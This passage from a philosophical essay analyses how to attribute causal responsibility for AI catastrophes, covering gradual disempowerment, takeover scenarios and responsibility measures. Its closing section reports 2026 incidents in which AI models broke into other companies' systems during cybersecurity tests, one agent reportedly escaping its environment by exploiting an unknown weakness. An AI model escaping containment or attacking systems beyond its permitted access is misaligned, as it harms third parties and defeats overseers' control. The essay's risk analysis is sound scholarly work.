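Anyone who asks whether AI would cause this outcome is therefore only asking how likely the outcome is.

The definition also counts humanity as having "survived" a permanent human tyranny, even though such a tyranny could leave people just as helpless. This makes the danger of losing our freedom without AI zero by definition, so we can't use it to measure how much AI adds to that danger.

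A better description would be that people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives and have no realistic way to regain that ability. This fits the ordinary idea of autonomy, which *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) describes as a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life without external control. The paper's examples of people who lack autonomy are slaves, prisoners and addicts, all of whom can lack it without AI being involved. Under this description, we again have to find out what AI contributed.

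### A dictator and a willing public

Suppose a dictator rules the whole world. AI systems watch everyone through cameras and phones and identify dissidents before they can organise. Nobody may choose a job, a home or a spouse without permission. This is loss of autonomy by the description that leaves AI out, but not in Cappelen and colleagues' sense, because the dictator is dominant and the AI systems work for him.

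How much AI contributed depends on what the dictator could have done without it. East Germany's secret police watched a whole country with informers and paper files. If AI only replaces the clerks, it contributes as little as it did in the case of the terrorists who already had the virus in a textbook. But a dictator has to pay informers and trust them, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) observes that even autocracies need some popular support or acquiescence, because states have always relied on people for labour, taxes and military service. If machines provided these instead, a dictator could ignore what people want.

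AI might have done little to bring a dictator to power but a great deal to keep his successors there for a thousand years. Suppose the chance of a lasting world dictatorship is 1 per cent without AI and 6 per cent with it. The extra 5 percentage points come from what AI can do, so AI development is non-trivially responsible for the loss of autonomy, though the dictator is also a cause.

In Krook's own scenario, an AI acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do, so people let it decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't look after their own interests.

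People can hand over decisions without losing their autonomy, as they do when they hire an accountant. They lose it when they can no longer take the decisions back, which may be long after they began to hand them over. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach's power doesn't disempower the players, because they have consented to it and it helps them. They can presumably also leave. Krook's public may not be able to take its decisions back, because people who stop making decisions lose the skill, and institutions may come to resist human decisions as slow and bad.

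Krook argues that no reward could compensate for this loss, just as enslaved people could not be truly happy, whatever their owners said. The comparison doesn't fully support his claim, since enslaved people never agreed to their captivity. But the severity of the loss has no bearing on its cause. If people delegated because AI decides well, AI development meets the working definition, even though everyone chose freely. It doesn't meet the definition if people were so tired of deciding that they would otherwise have handed their lives over to priests or astrologers, because they would have lost their autonomy without AI.

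### What people would lose, and how much power AI would need

Bales distinguishes power *over* others, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from power *to* do a broad range of things. Illegitimate power over someone always disempowers that person, but power to do things needn't disempower anyone. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and influential while everyone else becomes healthier. So if AI systems become powerful, people won't necessarily become powerless. Bales describes three forms that human disempowerment could take.

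| Form | What people lose | What AI systems would need to bring it about | Does it happen under the dictator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domination | Freedom from illegitimate power over them | The ability to control people, and a reason to use it | Yes, though a human dominates |
| Incapacitation | The capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and purpose | Control of people's actions, or of the resources they need | Yes, for most people |
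| Disenfranchisement | Humanity's influence over the course of civilisation | Control of most of civilisation's resources or major decisions | No, because one human still has that influence |

To dominate people, AI systems may need to fall within a narrow range of ability, strong enough to control people but weak enough that human labour is useful to them or human resistance is a threat. Bales calls this range the Goldilocks zone and isn't sure that it exists. Even within it, systems might do better by paying people than by forcing them, much as countries often gain more from trade than from war.

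Incapacitation doesn't require that balance, since a system could take what people need without having any goal about what they do. Incapacitation would be much more likely if AI systems had what Bales calls broadly scoped goals. For example, a stock-trading system might have the narrow goal of giving advice on one trade within the next minute, or the broad goal of making as much money as possible, forever, in which case it might always seek more.

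Bales's example of disenfranchisement is AI systems taking over the rest of the Milky Way and leaving Earth to us. People on Earth could live very well but would have no say in most of what civilisation did.

Cappelen and colleagues' definition combines two of these losses. Being unable to make meaningful choices is close to incapacitation, and being unable to control our destiny is close to disenfranchisement. In the galaxy example, people lose only their influence over civilisation's course. Cappelen and colleagues would presumably classify that as loss of control, which humanity survives. Under the dictator, humanity as a species keeps its influence, even though everyone except him loses theirs.

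Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI, and he finds the case for expecting such AI speculative. His conclusion applies to AI systems that actively seize power. He mentions in footnotes that many systems with modest goals might together have the same effect, but he leaves that possibility for another paper.

### Risks that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh develops the locust idea by distinguishing *decisive* from *accumulative* risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, such as a superintelligent system turning everything into paperclips. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

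Her example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices as weapons, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People are mostly coping. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and the authorities can't restore order because nobody trusts them enough. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI application is an existential threat, but together they have left society unable to withstand the blackout.

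Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis, which no single powerful bank causes. Banks gradually reduce the cash they hold, and for years nothing goes wrong because a bank that runs short can borrow from another. Then a shock that the system would once have absorbed causes a crisis. She notes that accumulative risk is harder to stop with a ban because there may be no alarming accident until it is too late.

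The trigger doesn't have to involve AI. Suppose that a severe shock, such as a pandemic or a large solar storm, arrives once a century. A resilient society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing each time, and a society that AI has weakened has a 1 in 10 chance. Over ten centuries the chances of collapse are

resilient: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1 per cent

weakened: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent

AI development has raised the probability by about 64 percentage points, even if a solar storm is the immediate cause. The late vaccine was different because it mattered only on one unlucky day. A fragile society is in danger from any shock, and at least one will occur over a thousand years.

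Kasirzadeh's longer list of AI's social risks also includes the energy used to train AI. The working definition leaves out both this energy use and the emissions.

Whether the collapse would be permanent is a separate question. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity ending. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that a global collapse would be irreversible.

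### Whether each deployment is a cause

If no single deployment of AI makes a noticeable difference, it may seem that none of them causes the catastrophe. Derek Parfit described a similar puzzle in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. By the end the victims are in agony, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself.

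He was writing about wrongness, but the torturers as a group are clearly the cause of the agony. AI development as a whole can be a cause of collapse in the same way. To see what this implies for the parts, imagine adding *n* deployments one at a time. The total rise in the probability of the catastrophe *D* is the sum of the rises at each step:

P(*D* | *n* deployments) − P(*D* | none) = Σ [P(*D* | *i* deployments) − P(*D* | *i* − 1 deployments)]

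If a million deployments raise the probability of loss of autonomy by 10 points, they raise it by an average of one in ten million each. Together they meet the working definition, even though the average deployment doesn't. Some deployments will contribute more than others. Giving AI control of a national power grid might matter a great deal, while a chatbot for a shoe shop might hardly matter at all.

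This way of counting assumes that some step could make the difference. Shelly Kagan defended a similar assumption in 2011, arguing that if many small acts turn a good outcome into a bad one, at least one of them must make the difference. Julia Nefsky replied that perhaps none of them does, because the boundary between the outcomes may be vague.

Which of them is right about AI may depend on whether the outcome is extinction or loss of autonomy. Extinction happens at a definite moment, when the last person dies, so some deployment could have made the difference between survival and extinction, even if nobody will ever know which. Loss of autonomy has no definite day on which people's choices stop being meaningful. There may therefore be no single deployment that took their autonomy away, and the sum above treats a vague outcome as if it were precise.

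In a 2017 paper, Nefsky argued that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it. The act helps if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to occur partly because too few people act that way. Under this test, most early deployments help to cause the loss of autonomy, because people might still have stayed in charge if there had been fewer deployments. Deployments that come after the loss is irreversible don't help to cause it.

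So the whole and many of its parts are causally responsible, but usually only the whole is non-trivially responsible. This is enough to support premise two, which is about AI systems in general.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe the slow loss of autonomy in the most detail. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, shop and protest, but mainly because these systems can't work without people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxes from people. Workers' pay has made up about 60 per cent of the US economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

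AI could end that dependence even if no AI system plots against anyone. Companies that keep humans in charge lose to competitors that don't. Young people stop training for work that machines will soon do, which makes the machines more necessary. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each change makes the others harder to resist, because companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money to influence laws and public opinion.

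This is a case of double prevention, like that of the fighter pilot and the bomber. Being useful protected people from neglect, and AI removes that protection. Under the working definition, AI development is responsible, because machines displace people through their capabilities and, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, developing AI makes loss of autonomy much more likely. Competition between firms is also a cause, but firms competed for centuries while still needing workers.

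Disempowerment can be *relative* or *absolute*. In relative disempowerment, people remain rich, perhaps richer than ever, but most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford land, energy or food, even though the economy is booming. Humanity might count as having survived relative disempowerment, which resembles disenfranchisement, whereas absolute disempowerment is incapacitation or worse. Since the same process could lead from one to the other, there may be no clear point at which humanity stops surviving.

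Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, leave out most of what societies do. In his view, all the feedback in their scenarios makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people then decide whether to go through.

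Jedlička's criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and explain why they might fail. But strikes, bans and new political parties could all interrupt the process, and Jedlička is right that a forecast that ignores them will overestimate the probability of losing autonomy. This doesn't affect what would have caused the loss if people gave up their autonomy anyway. Human decisions would be among the causes, as they were when generals handed over their weapons, and so would AI.

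Jedlička also suggests that the worst disruption might come from people's *expectation* of advanced AI, which he calls a social singularity. If that disruption destroyed humanity before anyone built such AI, the working definition would exclude it, just as it excludes the war over a system that nobody finished.

### Whether "extremely powerful" means whatever ends humanity

Accumulative risk is also a problem for the two-premise argument. Vredenburgh objects that a technical plateau, where the science proves too hard, wouldn't protect us from this risk, because mediocre systems in every bank, ministry and army could still make society fragile. Cappelen and colleagues reply with their example of weak systems that end humanity over centuries. They don't count this case as a plateau, because the systems were powerful enough to end humanity.

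Defining "extremely powerful" as "whatever ends humanity" sounds like a trick. Premise two would then mean only that if AI ends humanity, it will end humanity, which is trivially true.

But the reply is only that systems which *did* end humanity must have been *able* to. It doesn't follow that systems able to end humanity will do so, just as a match that could burn down a house may never be lit. Premise two is that systems with the power to destroy humanity will use it or let it take effect, which could easily be false. Cappelen and colleagues need the distinction between being able to end humanity and doing so, because in two of their survival stories humanity survives even though extremely powerful systems exist. Those stories would be contradictory if "extremely powerful" meant "ends humanity".

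The original paper's wording makes the difference easy to miss. Svarc notes that it seems to treat avoiding "existential risk from extremely powerful AI systems" as interchangeable with avoiding the destruction of humanity by AI. However, AI could pose an existential risk without ever destroying humanity.

The reply's definition does make it trivial that a technical plateau protects humanity from AI. Any AI that ended humanity would show that there had been no plateau, so no such catastrophe could count against the claim. The definition also means that a plateau is no longer a fact about science alone, because whether weak systems are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe depends on how much people hand over to them. If technical progress stopped tomorrow, researchers might still not know whether AI had plateaued in this sense until they saw what society did with the systems it already had.

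The reply also needs a limit on what counts as causing extinction. The scheduling system that sent the vaccine to the wrong depot made the difference between survival and extinction that day. If that made it extremely powerful, so is nearly any software that something important depends on. The working definition supplies a limit, since it counts a kind of AI as extremely powerful if its use over the time frame would have a more than negligible chance of ending humanity through its capabilities. One could try to estimate that chance in advance, and premise two would still be a much stronger claim, because a more than negligible chance is far from a certainty.

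Lowering the standard in this way makes premise one easier to believe. It makes premise two harder to believe, because many of the systems that now qualify would be dangerous only if people used them carelessly for centuries, which might not happen.

Vredenburgh's complaint about low wellbeing is stronger than Cappelen and colleagues allow. They suggest that if AI systems controlled humans, lasting misery would seem to require that the systems intended it. Absolute disempowerment is a counterexample, because rising prices for land and energy could impoverish people without anyone intending it. Those people might be able to vote and choose between jobs, with nobody giving them orders, but the jobs would no longer pay enough to live on. Whether they had also lost their autonomy would depend on whether a choice between bad options is meaningful.

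## Full causal attribution and what it adds

Suppose the drone war leaves a few thousand survivors, who hold an inquiry into it. The working definition lets them conclude that AI development was a cause of the war, that it did its damage through what the drones could do, and that the war wasn't a fluke. Few inquiries would stop there. The survivors would also want to know:

1. Which of the causes was *the* cause?
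2. How much did each cause contribute?
3. By what path did each cause lead to the war?
4. Which people, organisations and machines acted along that path?
5. Who is to blame?

A full causal attribution answers all five questions, whereas the minimal notion requires only that some causal path run through AI's capabilities.

### Which cause was "the" cause

Lewis thought that when people single out one cause from many, they are only showing which part of the story interests them. Experiments suggest that their choices follow a pattern. In *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008), participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Professors and administrative assistants both regularly take them, but only the assistants are allowed to. One day, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message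 and has no pens left.

Participants agreed much more strongly that the professor had caused the problem than that the assistant had. But each had taken one pen, and if either had left it on the desk, the receptionist could have written down the message. The study tested the philosopher Julia Driver's suggestion that people might simply be picking out whatever was unusual. In the story, professors and assistants both usually took pens, so the two cases differed only in whether the rule allowed it.

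Sytsma, Livengood and Rose (2012), in *Two types of typicality*, describe a similar result. A company's computer crashes if two people log in at once, so the company allows logins only from the ground floor. Lauren logs in from the ground floor at the same moment that Jane logs in from the second floor, and the computer crashes. Neither knew about the other. People are significantly more likely to say that Jane caused the crash than that Lauren did, although both logins were needed.

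One way to build this habit into a theory is to rank causes by how normal the world would have been without them. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) applies this ranking to the pens. To test whether the professor was a cause, we imagine that only the assistant took a pen, in which case everyone obeys the rules. To test the assistant, we imagine that only the professor took one, in which case someone still breaks them. Both count as causes, but the professor ranks higher because the world without his act is more normal. According to *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), adding normality also helps with what it calls the problem of disagreement. Two people can agree on every fact about how a disaster happened and still name different causes, because they have different ideas of what was normal.

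Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe put numbers on the idea in 2017. They proposed that people judge a cause by imagining alternatives, and that they imagine normal alternatives more often than abnormal ones. Let P(*C*) be how readily someone imagines the cause *C* occurring. Then

strength of *C* = P(not-*C*) × *N* + P(*C*) × *S*

where *N* is 1 if the outcome would have failed to occur without *C*, with everything else as it was, and 0 if it would have occurred anyway. *S* is the probability that the outcome occurs when *C* does and the other factors vary as they normally would.

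Suppose, with invented numbers, that people readily imagine the assistant taking a pen (0.9) but not the professor (0.1). The problem arose only because both took a pen, so *N* is 1 for each. The professor scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the assistant scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

The formula also makes a prediction that nobody had tested. If one missing pen had been enough to cause the problem, *N* would be 0 and *S* would be 1 for both the professor and the assistant, and each score would be P(*C*). The assistant would then score 0.9 and the professor 0.1. So when either event is enough by itself, people should judge the abnormal one to be *less* of a cause. Icard and colleagues ran two studies and found this effect.

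This result is odd when applied to AI. Suppose that four of the five laboratories with lethal viruses were allowed to build their systems, and the fifth broke a treaty by building one. Under the formula, the treaty-breaker would be the least of the five causes. The formula may accurately describe how people think, but an inquiry would be unwise to adopt it.

It's also possible that these experiments don't measure beliefs about causation at all. Knobe describes one explanation, on which people try to reason as scientists would but other factors interfere. Sytsma and colleagues think, more radically, that when ordinary people say someone "caused" a bad outcome, they usually mean something closer to "is morally responsible for it." If so, people's judgments should depend on how the professor himself usually behaves and not on how other professors do, since "everybody was doing it" is a poor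 excuse. A habitual pen-taker should then seem more of a cause than someone who took a pen once, even though taking a pen is more typical of the habitual taker.

The evidence against them was thin because it came from comparing two separate studies after the fact, with students in two countries and only 18 participants in one study. Sytsma and colleagues began their own series of studies by giving 151 people one of three versions of the pen story, which varied whether professors usually took pens and whether assistants did. They report that the results of the series fit their view and not the rival one.

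If they are right, public opinion after a disaster would be weak evidence about what caused it. The headline "Human error, not AI, caused the crisis" might only mean that a person broke a rule and the AI didn't. Public opinion would be even weaker evidence after gradual disempowerment, which may involve no broken rules. People who looked for "the" cause by looking for a violation would find none, though AI development would still have been a cause.

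### How much each cause contributed

Under the definitions considered so far, something either is a cause or isn't. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) uses elections to show what this leaves out. If a candidate wins 11–0, each of the eleven voters is a cause of the victory under the Halpern–Pearl definition, which the paper uses. So is each of the six winning voters in a 6–5 election. But each of those six seems to matter more, because any of them could have changed the result alone.

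Call a cause *critical* if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the cause critical. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0.

In the 6–5 election, every winning vote is already critical, so *k* is 0 and each winning voter has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote could decide the result, so *k* is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6.

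The same reasoning applies to the five laboratories, each of which released a virus that was enough to kill everyone. To make any one laboratory critical, we have to suppose that the other four built nothing. That takes four changes, so each laboratory's degree of responsibility is 1/5. AI development as a whole, treated as one variable, passes the but-for test and so has degree 1. An inquiry could therefore assign AI development the highest degree of responsibility while assigning no laboratory a degree above 1/5.

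The measure is less definite when there is a backup cause. Suppose the AI system kills everyone in 2060, before a nuclear war can do so in 2900. If we may hold fixed the fact that the war killed nobody, AI development is already critical and has degree 1. If we find it too strange to consider a lethal war that kills nobody, we have to cancel the war plans instead, and that one change lowers AI's degree to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern find the same two answers for Suzy, whose rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have. They think the lower figure captures something significant, because it reflects how near another cause was. The war plans and Billy's throw have degree 0 either way.

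There is some evidence that people think along these lines. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups of players had to count triangles, and participants judged how responsible each player was for the group's result. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these judgements better than either a simple counterfactual test or a model based only on how far each player's count was from the right answer.

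The measure ignores the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. They write that each person has degree of responsibility 1/2. By their own definition it should be 1, because the porch would have held if either load had been missing. The complaint they draw from the example is still fair, because many people would hold the person who dumped 900 pounds more responsible.

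Their remedy is to give each cause a weight and to compare it with the total weight of the changes needed to make it critical:

weight of the cause / (weight of the cause + weight of the changes)

This doesn't help with the porch as described, because each load is already critical without any changes. It does help with a weaker porch that can bear only 50 pounds, where either load alone would have been enough to collapse it. The heavier load then has degree 900/1,000, or 0.9, and the lighter one has 0.1. For AI laboratories, somebody would have to decide what to weigh, and money, computing power and the number of people each virus infected would all give different answers.

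### Shares that add up to more than 100 per cent

Degrees of responsibility can add up to more than one, so they are not shares of a whole. The five laboratories' degrees of 1/5 do add up to one, but in the 11–0 election the eleven degrees of 1/6 add up to 11/6, or about 183 per cent. In the 6–5 election, the total is 600 per cent.

The percentages attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100. If two causes are both necessary, removing either one prevents the whole outcome, so all of it can be attributed to each. Phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that can damage the brain, is an example. The damage requires both a genetic fault and a diet containing phenylalanine, which is found in most protein. Doctors can prevent nearly all of the damage by changing the diet, and none of it would occur without the genetic fault, so it makes no sense to ask whether the damage is 60 per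 cent genetic.

The same goes for the drone war. If it would not have happened without AI command of the drones, and would not have happened without the governments' red lines, then AI and the governments were each 100 per cent responsible in this sense. People often argue as though responsibility were a fixed total, so that blaming a careless government reduces the blame on AI.

Other measures do divide a fixed total. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proposed one in 2009, based on how often a cause is a necessary part of a group of events that was sufficient for the outcome. Another is the Shapley value, a tool from game theory for dividing what a group achieves. It is based on how often each cause completes the outcome when the causes are added one at a time, in every possible order. Chockler and Halpern mention that Halpern was working with Itzhak Gilboa on a definition that used the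 Shapley value. It was meant to distinguish the only voter in a 1–0 election from one of the 100 voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election. Both have a degree of responsibility of 1, but the second voter can reasonably say that plenty of other people voted the same way.

To see how much the choice of measure matters, suppose laboratory A builds a misaligned system that can end humanity only if it gets enough robots. Laboratories B and C each supply enough robots on their own. The catastrophe then requires A and at least one of B and C.

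- By Chockler and Halpern's measure, A is critical and has degree 1. B would be critical if C had supplied nothing, so B has degree 1/2, and so does C.
- Three groups of laboratories were sufficient: A with B, A with C, and all three together. A is necessary to all three groups, while B and C are each necessary to one. If we count these and divide by the total of five, A gets 3/5 and the others get 1/5 each.
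- The laboratories could arrive in six different orders. A completes the catastrophe in four of them, and B and C complete it in one each, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

| Laboratory | Degree of responsibility | Share of necessary places | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/6 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 1 |

All three measures rank A first, but their results have little else in common. A claim that A was "60 per cent responsible" would therefore depend as much on the choice of formula as on the facts of the catastrophe.

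Dividing a fixed total also loses information. Five laboratories get a Shapley value of 1/5 each whether each one's system is sufficient for the catastrophe or all five are necessary, but one laboratory's withdrawal would prevent the catastrophe only in the second case. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each laboratory 1/5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it is more informative for anyone deciding which laboratory to stop. A measure that adds up to 100 per cent is more convenient for dividing a bill.

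Alex Kaiserman's *More of a Cause* (2018), a survey of this debate, explains the disagreement by distinguishing two ideas of what causes do. If causes are things that make a difference to an outcome, we should measure how much the outcome depends on each, but if they are things that produce it together, we should measure how much each contributed. Kaiserman has used the idea of contribution to argue that wrongdoers should be liable to compensate for a loss only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing it.

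American courts often treat each wrongdoer as answerable for the whole injury. Chockler and Halpern cite the principle that a defendant's responsibility doesn't shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, and either would have broken it. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which suggests that they should pay $50 each. But under joint and several liability, if Billy can't pay, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. The owner can't collect more than $100 in total.

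### Whether causation comes in degrees at all

In *More of a Cause?* (2020), Carolina Sartorio argues that causation doesn't come in degrees. In her view, something is either a cause or it isn't, and the impression that some causes are more of a cause than others is an illusion.

The way these measures are described gives her position some support. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes causation as typically an all-or-nothing notion and presents the degree of responsibility as an extension of it. Chockler and Halpern even suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure. The number of changes needed to make a vote critical shows how close the vote came to deciding the election, which can vary while the vote remains just as much a cause. Similarly, the formula for the pens measures how readily people imagine alternatives, and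 the weighted version for the porch measures pounds of rubbish, both of which come in degrees whether or not causation does.

Some contributions to an outcome, however, are hard to describe without degrees. If one firm emits 90 per cent of the carbon that warms the planet by two degrees and another emits 10 per cent, it would be strange to deny that the first contributed more to the warming. Sartorio could reply that the warming has parts, and that the first firm caused more of them. That reply works for temperatures and pounds of rubbish, but it is harder to apply to extinction, because no laboratory causes 20 per cent of an extinction.

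The claim that AI would destroy humanity doesn't depend on which side of this argument is right. The only quantity in the working definition is a rise in risk, and risk comes in degrees. A 10 per cent risk is greater than a 1 per cent risk, even if a system that posed the smaller risk would be just as much a cause of any catastrophe it brought about.

### Paths and agents

Accident investigators usually spend more time on how a disaster unfolded than on how much each party contributed to it, because the sequence of events shows where someone could have stopped it. In the drone war, a rule that a person must approve every attack would have kept the red lines from leading to escalation. If a software error had caused the escalation instead, the same rule might also have helped, but so would better testing. Survivors who knew only that AI was a cause couldn't choose between these measures.

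Porter and colleagues draw such a path with diagrams that show which actor is responsible for which event, and in which of the four senses. The actors are AI systems, individual people and institutions. Their example is an invented collision at sea, in which a crewless ship steered by AI hits a traditional vessel and someone dies. They recommend establishing causal responsibility first. They also warn about what philosophers call the problem of many hands, which is that so many people influence a complex system that it becomes extremely hard to trace a result to individuals accurately and fairly.

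Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Chockler and Halpern prove that, in general, computing a degree of responsibility is at least as hard as a large class of logical puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The computation is easy for elections because the votes are all alike, but a society might have installed a million different AI systems that interact with one another and with its banks and ministries. Even an inquiry with a complete and correct model of the collapse might be unable to work out each system's degree of responsibility. It could still establish that the systems together were a cause, because that takes only a comparison with a world that never built them.

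### Who is to blame

In Beckers's examples, a train driver causes a death when the train hits a car that was crossing the line illegally, and a hotel guest causes damage by turning on a light and starting a short circuit. Neither is morally responsible, because neither could have known what would happen. Beckers therefore requires two conditions for moral responsibility in addition to causation. The agent must have had control over the action, and must have believed that a different action would have avoided responsibility for the outcome. Philosophers call the second an *epistemic* condition because it concerns what the agent knew or believed.

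The epistemic condition can be defined precisely in more than one way. In Braham and van Hees's 2012 version, as Beckers restates it, the condition depends on whether the agent could have chosen an action with a lower probability of *causing* the outcome. In a version based on the work of Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, it depends on whether the agent could have made the *outcome* less likely. Beckers invented a case to show that the two versions are not interchangeable.

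Two assassins have one switch each, and a bomb goes off if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the first will turn his on. The second turns on his own, which makes the explosion certain. The first leaves his off.

The second assassin is clearly responsible, since he knowingly raised the chance of an explosion from 60 to 100 per cent. But Beckers wires the bomb so that leaving a switch off can also help cause the explosion, by activating an extra detonator. Turning his switch on had only a 40 per cent chance of causing the explosion, while leaving it off had a 60 per cent chance. Braham and van Hees's condition would therefore excuse him, because he chose the option least likely to make him a cause.

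The condition based on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gives the right answer in this case but the wrong one in others. If ten members of a firing squad are each certain that the others will shoot, none of them can make the prisoner's death less likely, so under this condition none of them is responsible for it. Beckers finds this unacceptable. He compares actions first by how likely they make the outcome, and uses the chance of causing it only to break ties. An agent who couldn't have made the outcome less likely is still responsible for causing it if they could have avoided causing it without making it more likely.

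This answers a version of the developer's excuse that was left unanswered earlier. A laboratory that is certain its rivals will release equally lethal systems might admit that its own system would be a cause of extinction, but still deny responsibility because nothing it did could have changed humanity's chances of survival. If all five laboratories believe this, the condition based on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner excuses all of them, whereas Beckers' definition excuses none, because each could have avoided being a cause without reducing anyone's chances of survival.

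His measure of *degree* combines the two considerations:

degree = rise in the chance of the outcome + α × rise in the chance of causing it

The number α is the weight that the second consideration deserves, and that term counts as zero if the chance of causing the outcome falls. Suppose the laboratory thinks extinction is certain if it builds its system and 90 per cent likely if it doesn't. Building the system is certain to be one of the causes, whereas not building it can't be, so the laboratory's chance of causing extinction rises by 1 if it builds. If α is one half, its degree of responsibility is 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. Without the second term, it would be only 0.1. Beckers doesn't say what α should be, so the measure clarifies what the disagreement is about but doesn't settle it.

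Chockler and Halpern instead define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected before acting, averaged over all the situations the agent thought possible. In their own firing squad example, ten marksmen shoot, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

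So someone can cause a harm without being to blame for it, or deserve some blame without having caused it. A doctor who gives a patient a drug with an unknown side effect may be fully responsible, in the causal sense, for the patient's death, but the degree of blame is zero if the doctor had no reason to suspect the drug. If the side effect was in all the textbooks, blame depends on what the doctor *should* have believed. The developers of the missile-warning system that mistakes geese for an attack are in the doctor's position. The four laboratories that were still working on lethal systems when a fifth killed everyone are more like the marksmen with blanks, who deserve some blame even though they didn't cause the death.

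Even an agent who meets all of these conditions may not deserve blame. Beckers treats moral responsibility as necessary for blame but not sufficient. Blame also depends on how bad the outcome was compared with the alternatives, and on what the agent would have had to give up to act differently.

### A model that broke into another company

On 5 August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its AI models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular", an independent company that tests its models, had inadvertently given the model internet access (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). The model then exploited a security weakness in the other company's systems. Irregular replied that Anthropic, another developer, had disclosed the same fault the week before, and that the model had not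 escaped from its test environment or done anything sophisticated.

The harm was far from catastrophic, but the conditions in the working definition apply to a break-in as well as to an extinction. The model carried out the break-in, so its development was an actual cause. Development led to the break-in by giving the model the ability to find and exploit a weakness. The chance of such an accident wasn't negligible when the model was built. A person familiar with the matter told Gold that some tests deliberately give models limited internet access to make the tests realistic. Meta was also the third major AI company to disclose a break-in of this kind within a few weeks.

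Meta and Irregular both publicly located the fault in the set-up of the test. They may well be right, but on the minimal notion the AI was still a cause of the break-in. Cappelen and colleagues expected that people would always be tempted to put AI accidents down to human error, and in this case there was a real human error. But the break-in would not have happened if the connection had been closed, or if the model had been unable or unwilling to attack anybody. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the misconfiguration and the model's behaviour each have a degree of responsibility of 1.

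The pen experiments suggest why the misconfiguration gets most of the attention. The model was in the test to show how well it could attack computers, so everybody expected it to attack one, whereas leaving a connection open was a mistake. If we rank causes by how normal the world would have been without them, the misconfiguration comes first. One could also argue that breaking into a stranger's computers is abnormal for anyone, even someone who thinks it is part of an exercise. This disagreement is about norms, and more facts about the test would not resolve it.

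According to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, OpenAI's agent, whose break-in became public in July, reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown weakness, while at Meta and Anthropic somebody had left internet access open. The minimal notion gives the same verdict in all three cases. A full attribution would treat OpenAI's case very differently, because the AI's capabilities explain how it got out as well as what it did next, and checking the settings before each test would not have been enough to stop it.

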